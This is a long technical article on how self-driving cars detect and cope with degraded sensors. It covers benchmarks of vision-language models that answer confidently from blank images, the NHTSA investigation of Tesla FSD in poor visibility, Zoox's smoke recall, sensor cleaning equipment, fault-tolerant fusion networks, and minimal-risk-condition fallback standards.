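Object detectors attach a confidence value to each object they find. If the average falls from 90% to 70% on a familiar street, the image quality may have dropped. Another method runs several separately trained networks on the same image and measures how much their outputs differ. Fusion software can use either measure to decide how much to rely on each sensor.

However, a model can be highly confident even when its view is blocked. A classifier typically converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If "clear road" scores 4 and "obstacle" scores 0, the standard formula gives a probability of *e*⁴/(*e*⁴ + 1), or 98%, for a clear road. A smooth patch of mud on the lens might produce the same scores as smooth asphalt, and the model has no option for "cannot tell". A detector that misses a pedestrian behind the mud reports nothing at all, so there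 is no low confidence score to serve as a warning. Several networks trained on the same clean pictures may all make this mistake, and their agreement can then be mistaken for certainty.

Uncertainty is also a poor tool for diagnosis, because it can rise when a clean camera records something unusual, such as a carnival float.

Some newer driving models produce text as well as paths, which gives developers more to check. *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes several ways to catch unsupported statements in that text. Developers with access to a model's internals can examine the probability of each word or the model's uncertainty. Others can check the text against detailed maps, traffic rules or earlier sensor data.

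### Answers without a picture

A vision-language model could report in words that it cannot see the road. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 such models do, using a benchmark called DriveBench. The questions covered how other road users were moving, what would happen next and what the car should do. The models received clean pictures, completely black pictures, or pictures with one of 15 kinds of corruption, such as water splashes or lost frames.

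Another language model graded the answers out of 100. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, scored 75.8 on planning questions with clean pictures, 75.4 with corrupted ones and 73.2 with black ones. Well-written explanations also raised the score, so the researchers separately counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The results below are for questions about how an object was moving. Each question had three options, so random guessing would score about 33%.

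| Model | Clean picture | Black picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

People scored 93.3% with clean pictures and much lower with corrupted ones, so the corruption removed useful information. Four of the seven models did about as well with no picture. The questions named the camera and the object's position in the image, which was often enough for a plausible guess. The scores far below 33% may come from models that declined to choose, which is a better response to a black picture than a lucky guess.

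The models could recognise bad pictures to some extent. When a question mentioned that the picture was corrupted, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds of corruption, by up to 14 points, and models more often replied that they could not answer from the picture. They rarely said so without that prompt. When Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly what was wrong with the picture, it was right 57% of the time for weather and lighting. Its lowest score was 29%, for splashes and obstructions on the lens, which are the faults a car could most easily fix by washing.

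GPT-4o and the other models in DriveBench are now old, but smaller open models still have similar problems. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six models released in 2024 and 2025, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions about the scene and what the driver should do, first with clear-weather pictures and then with fog, rain or snow added to them. On average, the models changed only 29% of their answers, from 13% for Moondream to 39% for PaliGemma. Many answers should stay the same in fog, so this is not an error rate. But all six models were more accurate at night than on clear days, probably because the right answer to whether to switch on the headlights is usually "yes" at night.

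When shown a blank picture, the models sometimes refused to answer, but they often still confidently recommended an action. The prompts demanded a yes or no, which discouraged refusals. In a follow-up test, the models also had to give the visual evidence behind each answer, and they still often made unsupported recommendations.

In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) asked models each question twice, once with all the pictures needed to answer it and once with some missing. To judge whether a car is moving, for example, a model may need earlier frames as well as the latest one. Five models answered between 30% and 71% of the questions on which they should have abstained, though training can change this behaviour.

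Two of the models, Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, were then trained to answer the complete version of each question and abstain on the incomplete one. Unsupported answers fell from 30% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 51% to 1.7% for Qwen. Accuracy on complete questions rose from 67% to 82% for Gemma and from 55% to 84% for Qwen, so the drop in unsupported answers did not come from refusing every question.

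This is the most encouraging of the language-model results, but Nguyen and colleagues only withheld whole images and did not blur or soil any. A model that has learned to abstain when an image is missing may still answer confidently when mud covers part of one.

### Rare faults and false alarms

Any detector needs a threshold, and a lower one catches more faults but raises more false alarms. Serious degradation is rare, so most alarms from even a good detector can be false. Suppose a camera is degraded in 1 hour of 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those hours but raises a false alarm in 0.5% of the good ones. In 100,000 hours of driving, the detector catches 95 of the 100 degraded hours. The other 99,900 hours produce about 500 false alarms, so only about 16% of all alarms are real.

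The table compares this case with two variations, each over 100,000 hours.

| Case | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Degraded hours missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded 1 hour in 1,000 | 95 | 500 | 16% | 5 |
| Degraded 1 hour in 100, as in a slushy winter | 950 | 495 | 66% | 50 |
| 1 hour in 1,000, with a persistence check | 90 | 50 | 64% | 10 |

A robotaxi that stopped at every alarm in the first case would make about five needless stops for each justified one, and a human driver who got that many false warnings might start to ignore them. The same detector is far more useful in slush, as in the second case. A car could use a lower alarm threshold when dirty spray is likely, judging by the temperature and wiper use, and a higher one on a dry summer day.

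A persistence check raises an alarm only if the signs of a fault last. The third case assumes that a 10-second wait removes 90% of the false alarms but also 5 of the 95 real alarms. In 10 seconds, a car travels 139 metres at 50 kilometres an hour and 278 metres at 100. Waiting works well against brief disturbances, such as the shadow of a bridge, but does little about a long tunnel with plain walls, which can keep the sharpness score low for minutes.

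An intermittent fault may never last long enough to raise an alarm. If a camera repeatedly works for 100 seconds and then fails for two, a check that requires 10 straight seconds of failure will never catch it. A rule that adds up the bad seconds and raises an alarm after five in any ten minutes would catch this camera after about five minutes.

With graded alarms, a car matches its response to the strength of the evidence, which makes acting early less risky. On weak evidence, it might only start the washer or increase its distance to the car in front, which does little harm if the alarm is false. It can reserve slowing or stopping for stronger evidence, and it can act immediately if the picture disappears completely.

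In a car with driver assistance, the first grade of warning might be a message on the screen and the second a chime. A silent message annoys fewer people, but a driver who is not looking at the screen will miss it. If the message appears after two seconds, the chime follows five seconds later and the driver takes another two to react, a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 250 metres in those nine seconds.

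### The investigation of Tesla's FSD

A US investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, centres on the detection of poor visibility. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, and it relies only on cameras to detect what is on the road. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021. The system is supposed to recognise when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver. Tesla sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

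On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD switched on was in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Electrek reports that the car struck a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after reports of four crashes.

The count later rose to nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact, so drivers got no useful warning when FSD most needed supervision. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, the alert came late or not at all, and FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

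Tesla analysed the nine crashes and estimated that the updated detector may have affected three of them if the cars had had it. Affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, and the estimate implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six.

Nine may also be an undercount, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying relevant crashes consistently. Calculating a crash rate would also require the distance driven in poor visibility, and no such figure is public.

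On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and widened it from about 2.4 million vehicles to 3.2 million. According to Electrek, this is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, and it usually takes up to 18 months, which would be September 2027. In its opening summary, the agency extends its concern to the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated" and lists six more incidents for review.

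NHTSA followed up on 2 July with 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), several of them about the trade-off between false alarms and misses. The agency asks for the thresholds of two versions of the detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for each. It asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether this caused more misses. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view and then to alert the driver.

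The agency also asks Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requests any tests of how the change affected drivers. Softening an alert that is often false can be sensible, but it also makes a real one easier to miss.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks for all the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would catch what cameras miss, but this is a guess because Electrek has not seen the document.

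Tesla says that better use of the cameras solves the problem. In an April 2025 earnings call, the company said it had developed "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Even if this works as described, it would not recover light that fog or dust blocks before it reaches the camera.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also defended removing radar. In messages that Electrek published, he argued that ordinary radar adds more noise than useful signal and that cameras alone are safer than cameras combined with it. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better still, but argued that no suitable unit existed. Electrek disputes this, saying that high-resolution radar is now widely available.

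Tesla says on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA quotes statements that suggest otherwise, including a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether they imply that the system is more capable than it is.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on photon-counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and false braking. The August deadline still applied to the questions about the detector's error counts and the change to the alert. The investigation was still open at that point, and NHTSA had not ordered a recall.

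Most of these cases probably involved working cameras. The July letter lists glare, fog and airborne dust, and it defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear, which excludes ordinary rain and darkness. Under ISO 21448, the glare or dust was a triggering condition. The crashes therefore provide little evidence about how often Tesla's detector misses mud or a slipped lens. Those faults may be easier to detect in one respect, because they stay in the same place in the image, while fog is part of the scene.

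### A robotaxi in smoke

Smoke caused a similar problem for a driverless car on 20 June 2026. An empty robotaxi from Zoox, an American company, came to a fire that emergency crews had not yet closed off with cones, where heavy smoke obscured the scene. The car drove in, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it as it reversed, and the crews put cones across two of the three lanes.

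In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox states that its software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. The defect it describes is in how the software responds to an obscured scene, not in a sensor. The recall covered 105 vehicles. Zoox reported no injuries and found no other event of this kind.

Tesla's detector is supposed to alert a driver, but the Zoox car had nobody on board to alert. Zoox first tightened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires. On 15 July, 25 days after the event, it released new software to every affected vehicle on public roads.

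## Can cleaning or the remaining sensors make up the loss?

When a car detects mud on its front camera, it can wash the lens or get the missing information from its other sensors. Washing cleans only the outer surface, so it can't dry the inside of a housing, mend a crack or reconnect a cable. For those faults, and until a wash takes effect, the car depends on what its other sensors measure and on how well its fusion software ignores the bad data.

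### Cleaning equipment

Windscreen wipers can keep a camera behind the windscreen clear, but most sensors can't go there. WardsAuto's *I Can See Clearly Now* explains that glass can reflect lidar and radar beams back into the car, which reduces the sensors' range and resolution, and that a self-driving car needs sensors facing in every direction. Sensors on the outside need their own cleaning equipment.

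Waymo's *A fog blog* (2021) lists water-repellent films, airflow shaped to pass around the sensors, pulsed jets of air, and wipers as ways to keep sensors clear. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) adds heating elements and says the system keeps the sensors clear so that cars don't have to pull over. According to Engadget's *Waymo’s sixth-generation autonomous fleet has fewer sensors ‘without compromising safety’*, Waymo can fit stronger cleaning equipment to cars in colder cities. None of these accounts gives a measurement of how well the cleaning works.

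| Equipment | What it removes best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wiper | Drops, slush and wet dirt | Crosses the view and can smear dirt |
| Fluid jet | Mud, salt and insects | Empties a tank and leaves drops behind |
| Air jet | Drops and loose dust | Does little against dried mud |
| Heater | Ice and condensation | Slow |
| Water-repellent coating | Drops, which run off sooner | Wears off |
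| Ultrasonic vibration | Drops | Needs its own electronics |

Valeo's product page *LiDAR Cleaning* gives less than 1.5 seconds for a fluid wash, but 3 minutes and 40 seconds for defrosting from a cold start at −20°C. A heater is therefore most useful if it runs before the trip starts or continuously.

An air jet can also run continuously, without using fluid or blocking the camera's view. In *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026) built one for less than 100 euros from a blower, tubing and flat nozzles that send a curtain of air across the lens. They recorded a pedestrian for 100 seconds in each condition and counted the frames in which a small object detector found the person. It found them in every frame in dry weather, 8.3% of frames in rain and 41.6% in rain with the air curtain on. The test used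 one camera on one rainy December day, and the curtain could not remove the rain between the camera and the pedestrian.

### Spray from the car in front

In *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), Walz, Bijelic and colleagues measured how much wipers help in road spray. They fitted water nozzles to the back of one car and placed a test car in its spray. The test car had a camera behind the windscreen and two lidars on the roof.

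With both cars parked ten metres apart and the wipers off, the camera's object detector scored almost zero. With the wipers on, its average precision was 70.9% by day, 29.4% at night and 3.6% at night with the front car's brake lights on. The daytime score fell to 15.2% when the detected outline had to match the real car more closely, so the detector could often find the car but not judge its size and position well. The scores exclude images in which a wiper was visible, so they describe only the view between sweeps.

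In the driving tests, the spraying car overtook the test car, which was travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, and cut in. When the spraying car was only 10 kilometres an hour faster, the camera was unusable for three to four seconds, even with the wipers at full speed. The test car covered 50 to 67 metres in that time. The researchers counted the camera as unusable if a person could not have steered safely from its images. When the spraying car was 20 kilometres an hour faster, it pulled away sooner and the blockage lasted about a second.

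One lidar had a fixed housing and no cleaning system. In fine spray, the number of points it recorded fell from 2,015 to 128, a loss of 94%. The other lidar's whole housing spun, which flung the water off. It lost no points but picked up extra echoes from the spray, and the software misclassified some of them as objects. The radar tracked the car in front throughout, although Walz and colleagues inspected its data only by eye.

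### Limited fluid and blocked views

Fluid jets can remove dirt that air cannot, but the fluid supply is limited. Gustafsson and Karlsson (2019), in *Development of a LiDAR Cleaning System for Autonomous Trucks*, describe driverless Volvo trucks that use four lidars to navigate a dusty limestone mine in Norway. Workers fill the cleaning tank before each shift, and if the system uses up the fluid early, it cannot clean the sensors again until the next shift. Gustafsson and Karlsson found that better nozzles greatly reduced fluid use.

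Robotaxis have more sensors to wash. An engineer at the car parts supplier Continental told Consumer Reports that fluid consumption would be a concern for cars with 12 to 14 cameras, and that compressed air was a possible alternative. If a robotaxi has 17 cameras and lidars, and each wash uses 25 millilitres per sensor, a five-litre tank is enough for 11 complete washes. If slush made a wash necessary every five minutes, the tank would be empty in about an hour. Washing only the sensors that need it would make the fluid last longer, which is another reason to diagnose a fault correctly.

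Cleaning can also interrupt a sensor's view. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 21 metres during a 1.5-second wash. If fluid or foam blocks the lens throughout, the car should avoid washing two overlapping sensors at once and should, if possible, wash when nothing is close ahead. The software also needs a signal that a wash is under way, so that it does not treat the foam as a new fault. *Vehicle Self-Soiling from Exterior Cleaning Mechanisms* (2026) notes that the fluid can land elsewhere on the car and obstruct another sensor's view.

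### Losing the front camera

Suppose the front camera goes black as the car approaches a junction. The other sensors can replace some of the lost information.

| What the car needs to know | What can still supply it |
|---|---|
| Distance to the car ahead | Lidar and radar |
| Speed of the car ahead | Radar directly, lidar by comparing scans |
| Position of a pedestrian | Lidar, and radar less reliably |
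| Shape of the road | Lidar and a stored map |
| Lane markings | Side cameras, a map, and some lidars, because paint reflects more light than asphalt |
| Colour of the traffic light | Another camera that has the light in view |
| Brake lights and indicators | Another camera |

The car can therefore avoid hitting the vehicle in front and still run a red light. In simulator tests by Tao and colleagues, a car driving by lidar alone often ran red lights, even on routes where it could make out the road layout. A map can show where a traffic light is, but not whether it is red.

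The remaining cameras can make up for a failed one only if their views overlap enough. If six cameras with 70° views are spaced evenly around a car, neighbouring views overlap by 10°. When the front camera fails, the cameras beside it cover only the edges of its view, leaving a 50° gap straight ahead. Cameras with a 120° view would close the gap, but with the same number of pixels they would record 42% less detail per degree. A second front camera would keep the detail but add another lens to clean.

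Waymo's sixth-generation cars have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views all around (Waymo, 2024). The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, according to Engadget. Using fewer cameras saves money and cleaning fluid, but each one covers a larger share of the surroundings, so losing one may matter more.

### When sensors fail together

Common-cause failures limit how much safety extra sensors add. Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with a "beta factor", written *β*, the share of each sensor's failures that come from a cause common to all of them. If each of *n* sensors is blind for a fraction *p* of the time, the chance that all are blind together is roughly

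*P* = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ

The first term covers the shared cause and the second covers independent failures that happen to coincide. The table uses *p* = 1%.

| Sensors | All blind if failures are independent | All blind if 10% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.100% |
| Four | 0.000001% | 0.100% |

If three sensors fail independently, they will all be blind at once for about 0.6 seconds in a week of continuous driving. If a tenth of the failures share a cause (*β* = 0.1), the figure is about 10 minutes. A fourth sensor would make almost no difference, because the shared cause would disable it too. Reducing *β* would be more useful, for example by giving the sensors separate power supplies, mounting them in different places or adding a type of sensor that the shared cause doesn't affect.

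The spray tests illustrate the last option. A second camera behind the same windscreen would have lost its view along with the first, and the lidars also performed worse. Only the radar kept working well, and it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light.

### How fusion software can misuse a bad sensor

A working backup sensor helps little if the software mixes its data with bad data. Suppose a program scores the chance of an obstacle from 0 to 1 and brakes above 0.6. The lidar detects a pedestrian and gives a score of 1, while the muddy camera gives 0. If the program averages the two scores, the result is 0.5 and the car does not brake. Real fusion networks combine thousands of learned measurements in more complicated ways, but they can make the same kind of mistake.

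Systems that combine sensors can also become dependent on one of them. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested object detectors on altered recordings from nuScenes and scored them by average precision, out of 100.

| Network | All sensors working | No lidar | No cameras | Mud on the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
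| DETR3D (cameras only) | 34.9 | 34.9 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 0.0 | 59.7 | 67.2 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 | 65.0 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 | 65.6 |

When all sensors worked, SparseFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, scored about twice as high as DETR3D, which uses only cameras. Without lidar, SparseFusion scored zero, even though all six cameras still worked. Several other fusion networks failed in the same way. DETR3D could find objects from camera images alone, so the images contained enough information, but these fusion networks could not use it without lidar.

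The test behind the table measures how well a network finds objects such as cars and pedestrians and places them in three dimensions, which is what lidar does best. The score doesn't include reading traffic lights, so the fusion networks' loss of only about 8 to 11 points without cameras doesn't show that cameras matter less than lidar.

CMT avoided the collapse partly because its developers sometimes removed one sensor's data during training, so the network had to learn to work with the other. This method resembles the retraining that helped the Passat drive through mud, except that it removes a sensor's data entirely instead of altering the images.

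### Switching between expert networks

MoME, the system that Park and colleagues built, has three "experts", which are parts of the network that turn sensor data into detected objects. One uses only the cameras, one uses only the lidar and one uses both. For each place where an object might be, a small "router" selects one expert based on the nearby camera and lidar data. A bad lidar therefore can't affect the result from the camera expert.

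The researchers trained the experts on complete data and then froze them. They trained the router separately, removing the lidar data from a third of the examples and the camera data from another third. The correct choice in every example was the expert whose sensors were all present.

When the lidar data were missing, MoME's router sent 92% of the candidate objects to the camera expert, and when the camera images were missing, it sent all of them to the lidar expert. MoME also did better than CMT when the lidar covered only the 120° ahead, scoring 50.6 compared with 43.9.

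Switching between experts added only 4 milliseconds to CMT's 270. The researchers also tried running all three experts and keeping the most confident answer, but the score with working sensors fell to 33.4. The experts were trained separately, so 80% confidence from one did not mean the same as 80% from another.

With mud on the camera, MoME scored slightly below SparseFusion, and its router still sent 81% of candidates to the expert that used both sensors. MoME was trained only on complete sensor losses, so it had no examples of a partly usable camera. It works well when a sensor is unplugged but is not clearly better than existing networks when one is dirty.

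### Weighting each part of the picture

If mud covers a fifth of the camera image, the rest may still show the traffic light. Tao and colleagues therefore designed VG-SAF, a system that gives less weight to the damaged regions and keeps the others. It uses one front camera and one lidar.

The researchers first trained a separate network for each sensor. Each network estimates what is in view and how uncertain that estimate is at every point. A fault-injection program damaged the training data and recorded the damage in the 0-to-1 severity mask described earlier, here called *M*. The networks learned to match this target:

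log *V*(damaged) = log *V*(clean) + *αM*

*V* is the uncertainty, and *α* is 3 for the camera. A destroyed pixel should therefore be e³, or about 20, times as uncertain as a clean one, and a half-damaged pixel about 4.5 times as uncertain. The recorded damage is a better guide to uncertainty than the network's errors, because its prediction for an area hidden by mud can be right by chance, for instance when that area is empty road.

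The fusion stage then multiplies the data from each region by a weight:

*w* = *t* · exp(−*ηV*)

The exponential part handles local damage, and training sets *η*. If *η* were 0.5, a clean region with an uncertainty of 1 would keep 61% of its strength, while a muddy region with an uncertainty of 12 would keep about 0.2%. The other factor, *t*, divides the total weight between camera and lidar. It depends on how uncertain each sensor's more reliable regions are, so a blackout affects it far more than a small patch of mud. Neither sensor's share can fall below 15%, in case a bad sensor still provides something useful.

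The researchers compared VG-SAF with other systems on the 36 simulated routes described earlier, using the same basic networks and training data for every system. Driving scores are out of 100.

| System | Faulty camera | Faulty lidar | Both faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | Not tested |
| Both sensors, equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
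| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

Adding a healthy sensor with equal weight did not improve on the faulty sensor alone. VG-SAF did best, scoring 8.5 to 13.7 points higher than TransFuser. Both systems' scores varied by five to seven points across only three runs, so the size of each gain is uncertain, but VG-SAF scored higher in all three cases.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the weights themselves. In a separate test with about half of each sensor's data damaged, the typical error in the planned path was 1.3 metres without any weights, 0.4 metres with only the split between sensors, and 0.3 metres with the local weights as well. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers trained the system with the weights and then switched them off.

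VG-SAF was still far from safe. It completed 87% to 93% of the route on average, but infractions roughly halved its score. As with TransFuser, the study gives no score with working sensors. It also doesn't give a score for the healthy sensor alone in each case, so it is unclear whether weighting the sensors is better than ignoring the faulty one.

The system also largely missed shifts in colour, which raised the camera's uncertainty by only 10%, whereas mud raised it nearly twelvefold. Tao and colleagues suggest that the network is insensitive to such shifts. This could be harmless for following a road, but a colour fault matters at a traffic light, and the system would hardly reduce the weight it gives the camera.

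Another weakness is that VG-SAF cannot reject both sensors, because their weights always add up to one. As damage to both sensors got worse, the lidar's weight fell sharply but the camera's rose. VG-SAF does separately estimate how uncertain the whole planned path is, and another program could use that estimate to slow or stop the car. For a complete loss of signal, the researchers recommend an outside check on the sensor's health or a fallback.

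All the driving took place in a simulator, mostly with the same kinds of fault as in training, though on new routes and sometimes with more severe faults. Real mud may look different enough from the simulated faults to make the uncertainty estimates unreliable, and the system has not been tested with radar.

### Cameras alone or mixed sensors

Tesla and Waymo disagree about whether a self-driving car needs lidar and radar. Both are bringing robotaxis to the Detroit area, where WJR expects snow and ice to be one of the industry's toughest tests (*Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?*, 2026). WJR reports that Tesla is betting that relying only on cameras will cut costs and make large fleets affordable.

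The fusion results give some support to Elon Musk's argument that ordinary radar does more harm than good, since a network with an extra sensor can fail completely when it loses that sensor, and a car that never had lidar can't fail by losing it. But the same results show that better training largely solves the problem. With its lidar missing, MoME scored higher than the camera-only DETR3D, though DETR3D is an older network and a current one would be harder to beat.

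Waymo (2026) argues that "demonstrably safe AI requires equally resilient inputs" and that lidar and radar provide the necessary redundancy when a camera's view is limited. CleanTechnica's *New Waymo Driver* (2024) quotes the company as calling redundancies "essential". Waymo also disputes that mixed sensors have to be expensive, saying that lidar and radar have become much cheaper and that its 17-megapixel cameras let it use fewer than half as many cameras as before.

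Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, reports Musk as saying that pets are holding back the service because they are hard to see at night. Lambert argues that lidar and radar can handle this. Darkness is not a sensor fault, but a dirty lens makes a dark scene even harder to interpret, as the tests with spray and brake lights showed.

For handling sensor faults, the case for mixed sensors is stronger than the case for cameras alone. Extra cameras help when one camera breaks, but much less when salt film, low sun or spray affects them all. Tesla's crashes in poor visibility are under investigation for a similar weakness. Radar can still measure the distance to the car ahead in such conditions. The cost argument concerns how many cars a company can afford to run, not how well each car copes with a fault.

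Comparing the two fleets' crash rates would not isolate the effect of the sensors, even though both fleets will face the same slush in a Michigan winter. The companies also use different software and may operate in different areas and weather.

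## What should the car do between detecting a fault and reaching repair?

If washing fails and the other sensors cannot fully replace the lost view, the car has to either drive on with less information or stop. The best choice depends on the fault, the road and how far away help is.

| Option | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wash and check again | Dirt on the outer surface | Useless against a crack or a slipped lens |
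| Slow down | Shorter view ahead | Faster traffic comes up from behind |
| Avoid certain roads or manoeuvres | Poor view in one direction | The detour may need that view too |
| Finish the trip | Other sensors cover the loss | Another sensor may fail on the way |
| Drive to a depot | Repair needed, but the car still drives safely | The depot may be far away |
| Pull over | Driving on is unsafe, but the way to the roadside is visible | The car may have to cross a lane |
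| Stop in lane | No safe way to the roadside | Other vehicles may hit the car or get stuck behind it |
| Hand over to a human | A qualified person is ready to drive | Taking over takes several seconds |

The car would often try several of these in turn, usually starting with a wash because it takes little time or fluid. A failed wash also helps identify the cause. Suppose that 80% of blurred patches are dirt and 20% are cracks, and that each wash has an independent 90% chance of removing dirt. If the patch is still there after one wash, the chance of a crack is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08), or 71%. After two failed washes it is 96%, so a third would probably waste fluid.

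### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines the levels of driving automation and is the source of the usual vocabulary. At Level 3, the automated driving system (ADS) drives, but a human must be ready to take over. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis, the ADS must handle its own fallback within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in.

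SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, so a system that can do one may be unable to do the other. In one SAE example, a radar fault stops a Level 3 system from reliably detecting objects in its path. The system asks the human to take over, then slows down and keeps driving for several seconds while it waits. A Level 4 car with a serious fault might instead switch on its hazard lights, park on the shoulder and call for help.

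According to SAE, the minimal risk condition (MRC) at the end of a fallback can be a stop in the car's current lane, at the roadside or back at the fleet's base. On the way there, a Level 4 car may limit its own speed and steering, which SAE calls "limp-home mode".

If a failure is so severe that the ADS can no longer control the car, a separate vehicle function should bring the car to a controlled stop in its path. SAE calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and does not count it as reaching an MRC. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives a sensor example of each. When several redundant sensors contradict one another, the ADS orders a stop in the car's path, which counts as an MRC. When an insect swarm blinds several sensors at once and incapacitates the ADS, the same stop counts as failure mitigation.

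The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to separate the minimal risk condition (MRC) a damaged system can attain from the one people should expect of it. This distinction affects how to judge the design. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, even a perfect automated driving system (ADS) may have to stop in its lane. If a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, stopping in the lane may again be the best the ADS can do. But the car could have reached the shoulder if its sensors still worked, so the ADS has failed to meet the expected standard.

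This distinction is useful for sensor faults because, without it, a manufacturer could fit too few sensors, define a stop in lane as the minimal risk condition, and claim that the car always achieves it.

### Three ways to stop

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of the standard ISO 23793, covers the manoeuvre that takes a car to its MRC. It sets requirements for two simple types. In a straight stop (type 1), the car brakes without steering. In an in-lane stop (type 2), it also steers to stay in its lane. ISO (2024) has since registered a project for a second part on the road shoulder stop (type 3). An early proposal on the British standards body's website (BSI, *Intelligent transport systems*) had five types, including stops in an adjacent lane and in a parking lane, and numbered the shoulder stop type 4.

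A straight stop needs the least information, but it can be dangerous on a bend. A car braking from 100 kilometres an hour at 4 m/s² travels about 96 metres. On a curve with a 500-metre radius, a straight stop would leave the car roughly 9 metres from where its lane would have taken it. An in-lane stop requires information about the lane's path, and a shoulder stop also requires confirmation that the shoulder is clear.

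The aim under ISO 23793 is the safest achievable stop rather than the quickest. Braking hard may surprise the driver behind. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe their earlier simulations of a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road. The car brakes in a straight line with another vehicle following. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that stopping this way could be unsafe.

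ISO reserves the manoeuvre for cases in which the ADS cannot continue driving. A temporary stop within the ODD does not count as one, so a car could wait in a lay-by while a heater clears its lens and then carry on. But once the manoeuvre has started, the ADS cannot return to normal driving automatically, so a false alarm that triggers it stops the car and requires a human to intervene.

A car that suddenly loses every sensor still needs room to stop. At 50 kilometres an hour, with half a second to react and braking of 4 m/s², it travels 31 metres before stopping. The German research project UNICAR*agil* developed a system called Safe Halt for such cases. While the main system works, it continually plans an emergency path with a maximum speed at each point. If the main system fails, Safe Halt follows the latest path and uses a separate set of obstacle detectors to adjust the speed. Those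 detectors need protection from mud that blinds the main sensors, or the backup will fail too.

### Continuing with less

Engineers often describe a system that survives a fault as "fail-operational" or "fail-safe", but they use the terms inconsistently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviews the competing uses and proposes definitions based on whether the system stays safe, whether it still does its job, and how well.

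| Term | What happens after the fault | Example with a front camera |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | The system does its job at full performance | A second camera takes over completely |
| Fail-degraded | It does its job safely at reduced performance | The view gets shorter and the car slows to match |
| Fail-safe | It stops doing its job and stays safe | The car parks in a safe place |
| Fail-unsafe | It cannot maintain a safe state | The car keeps its speed with a black picture |

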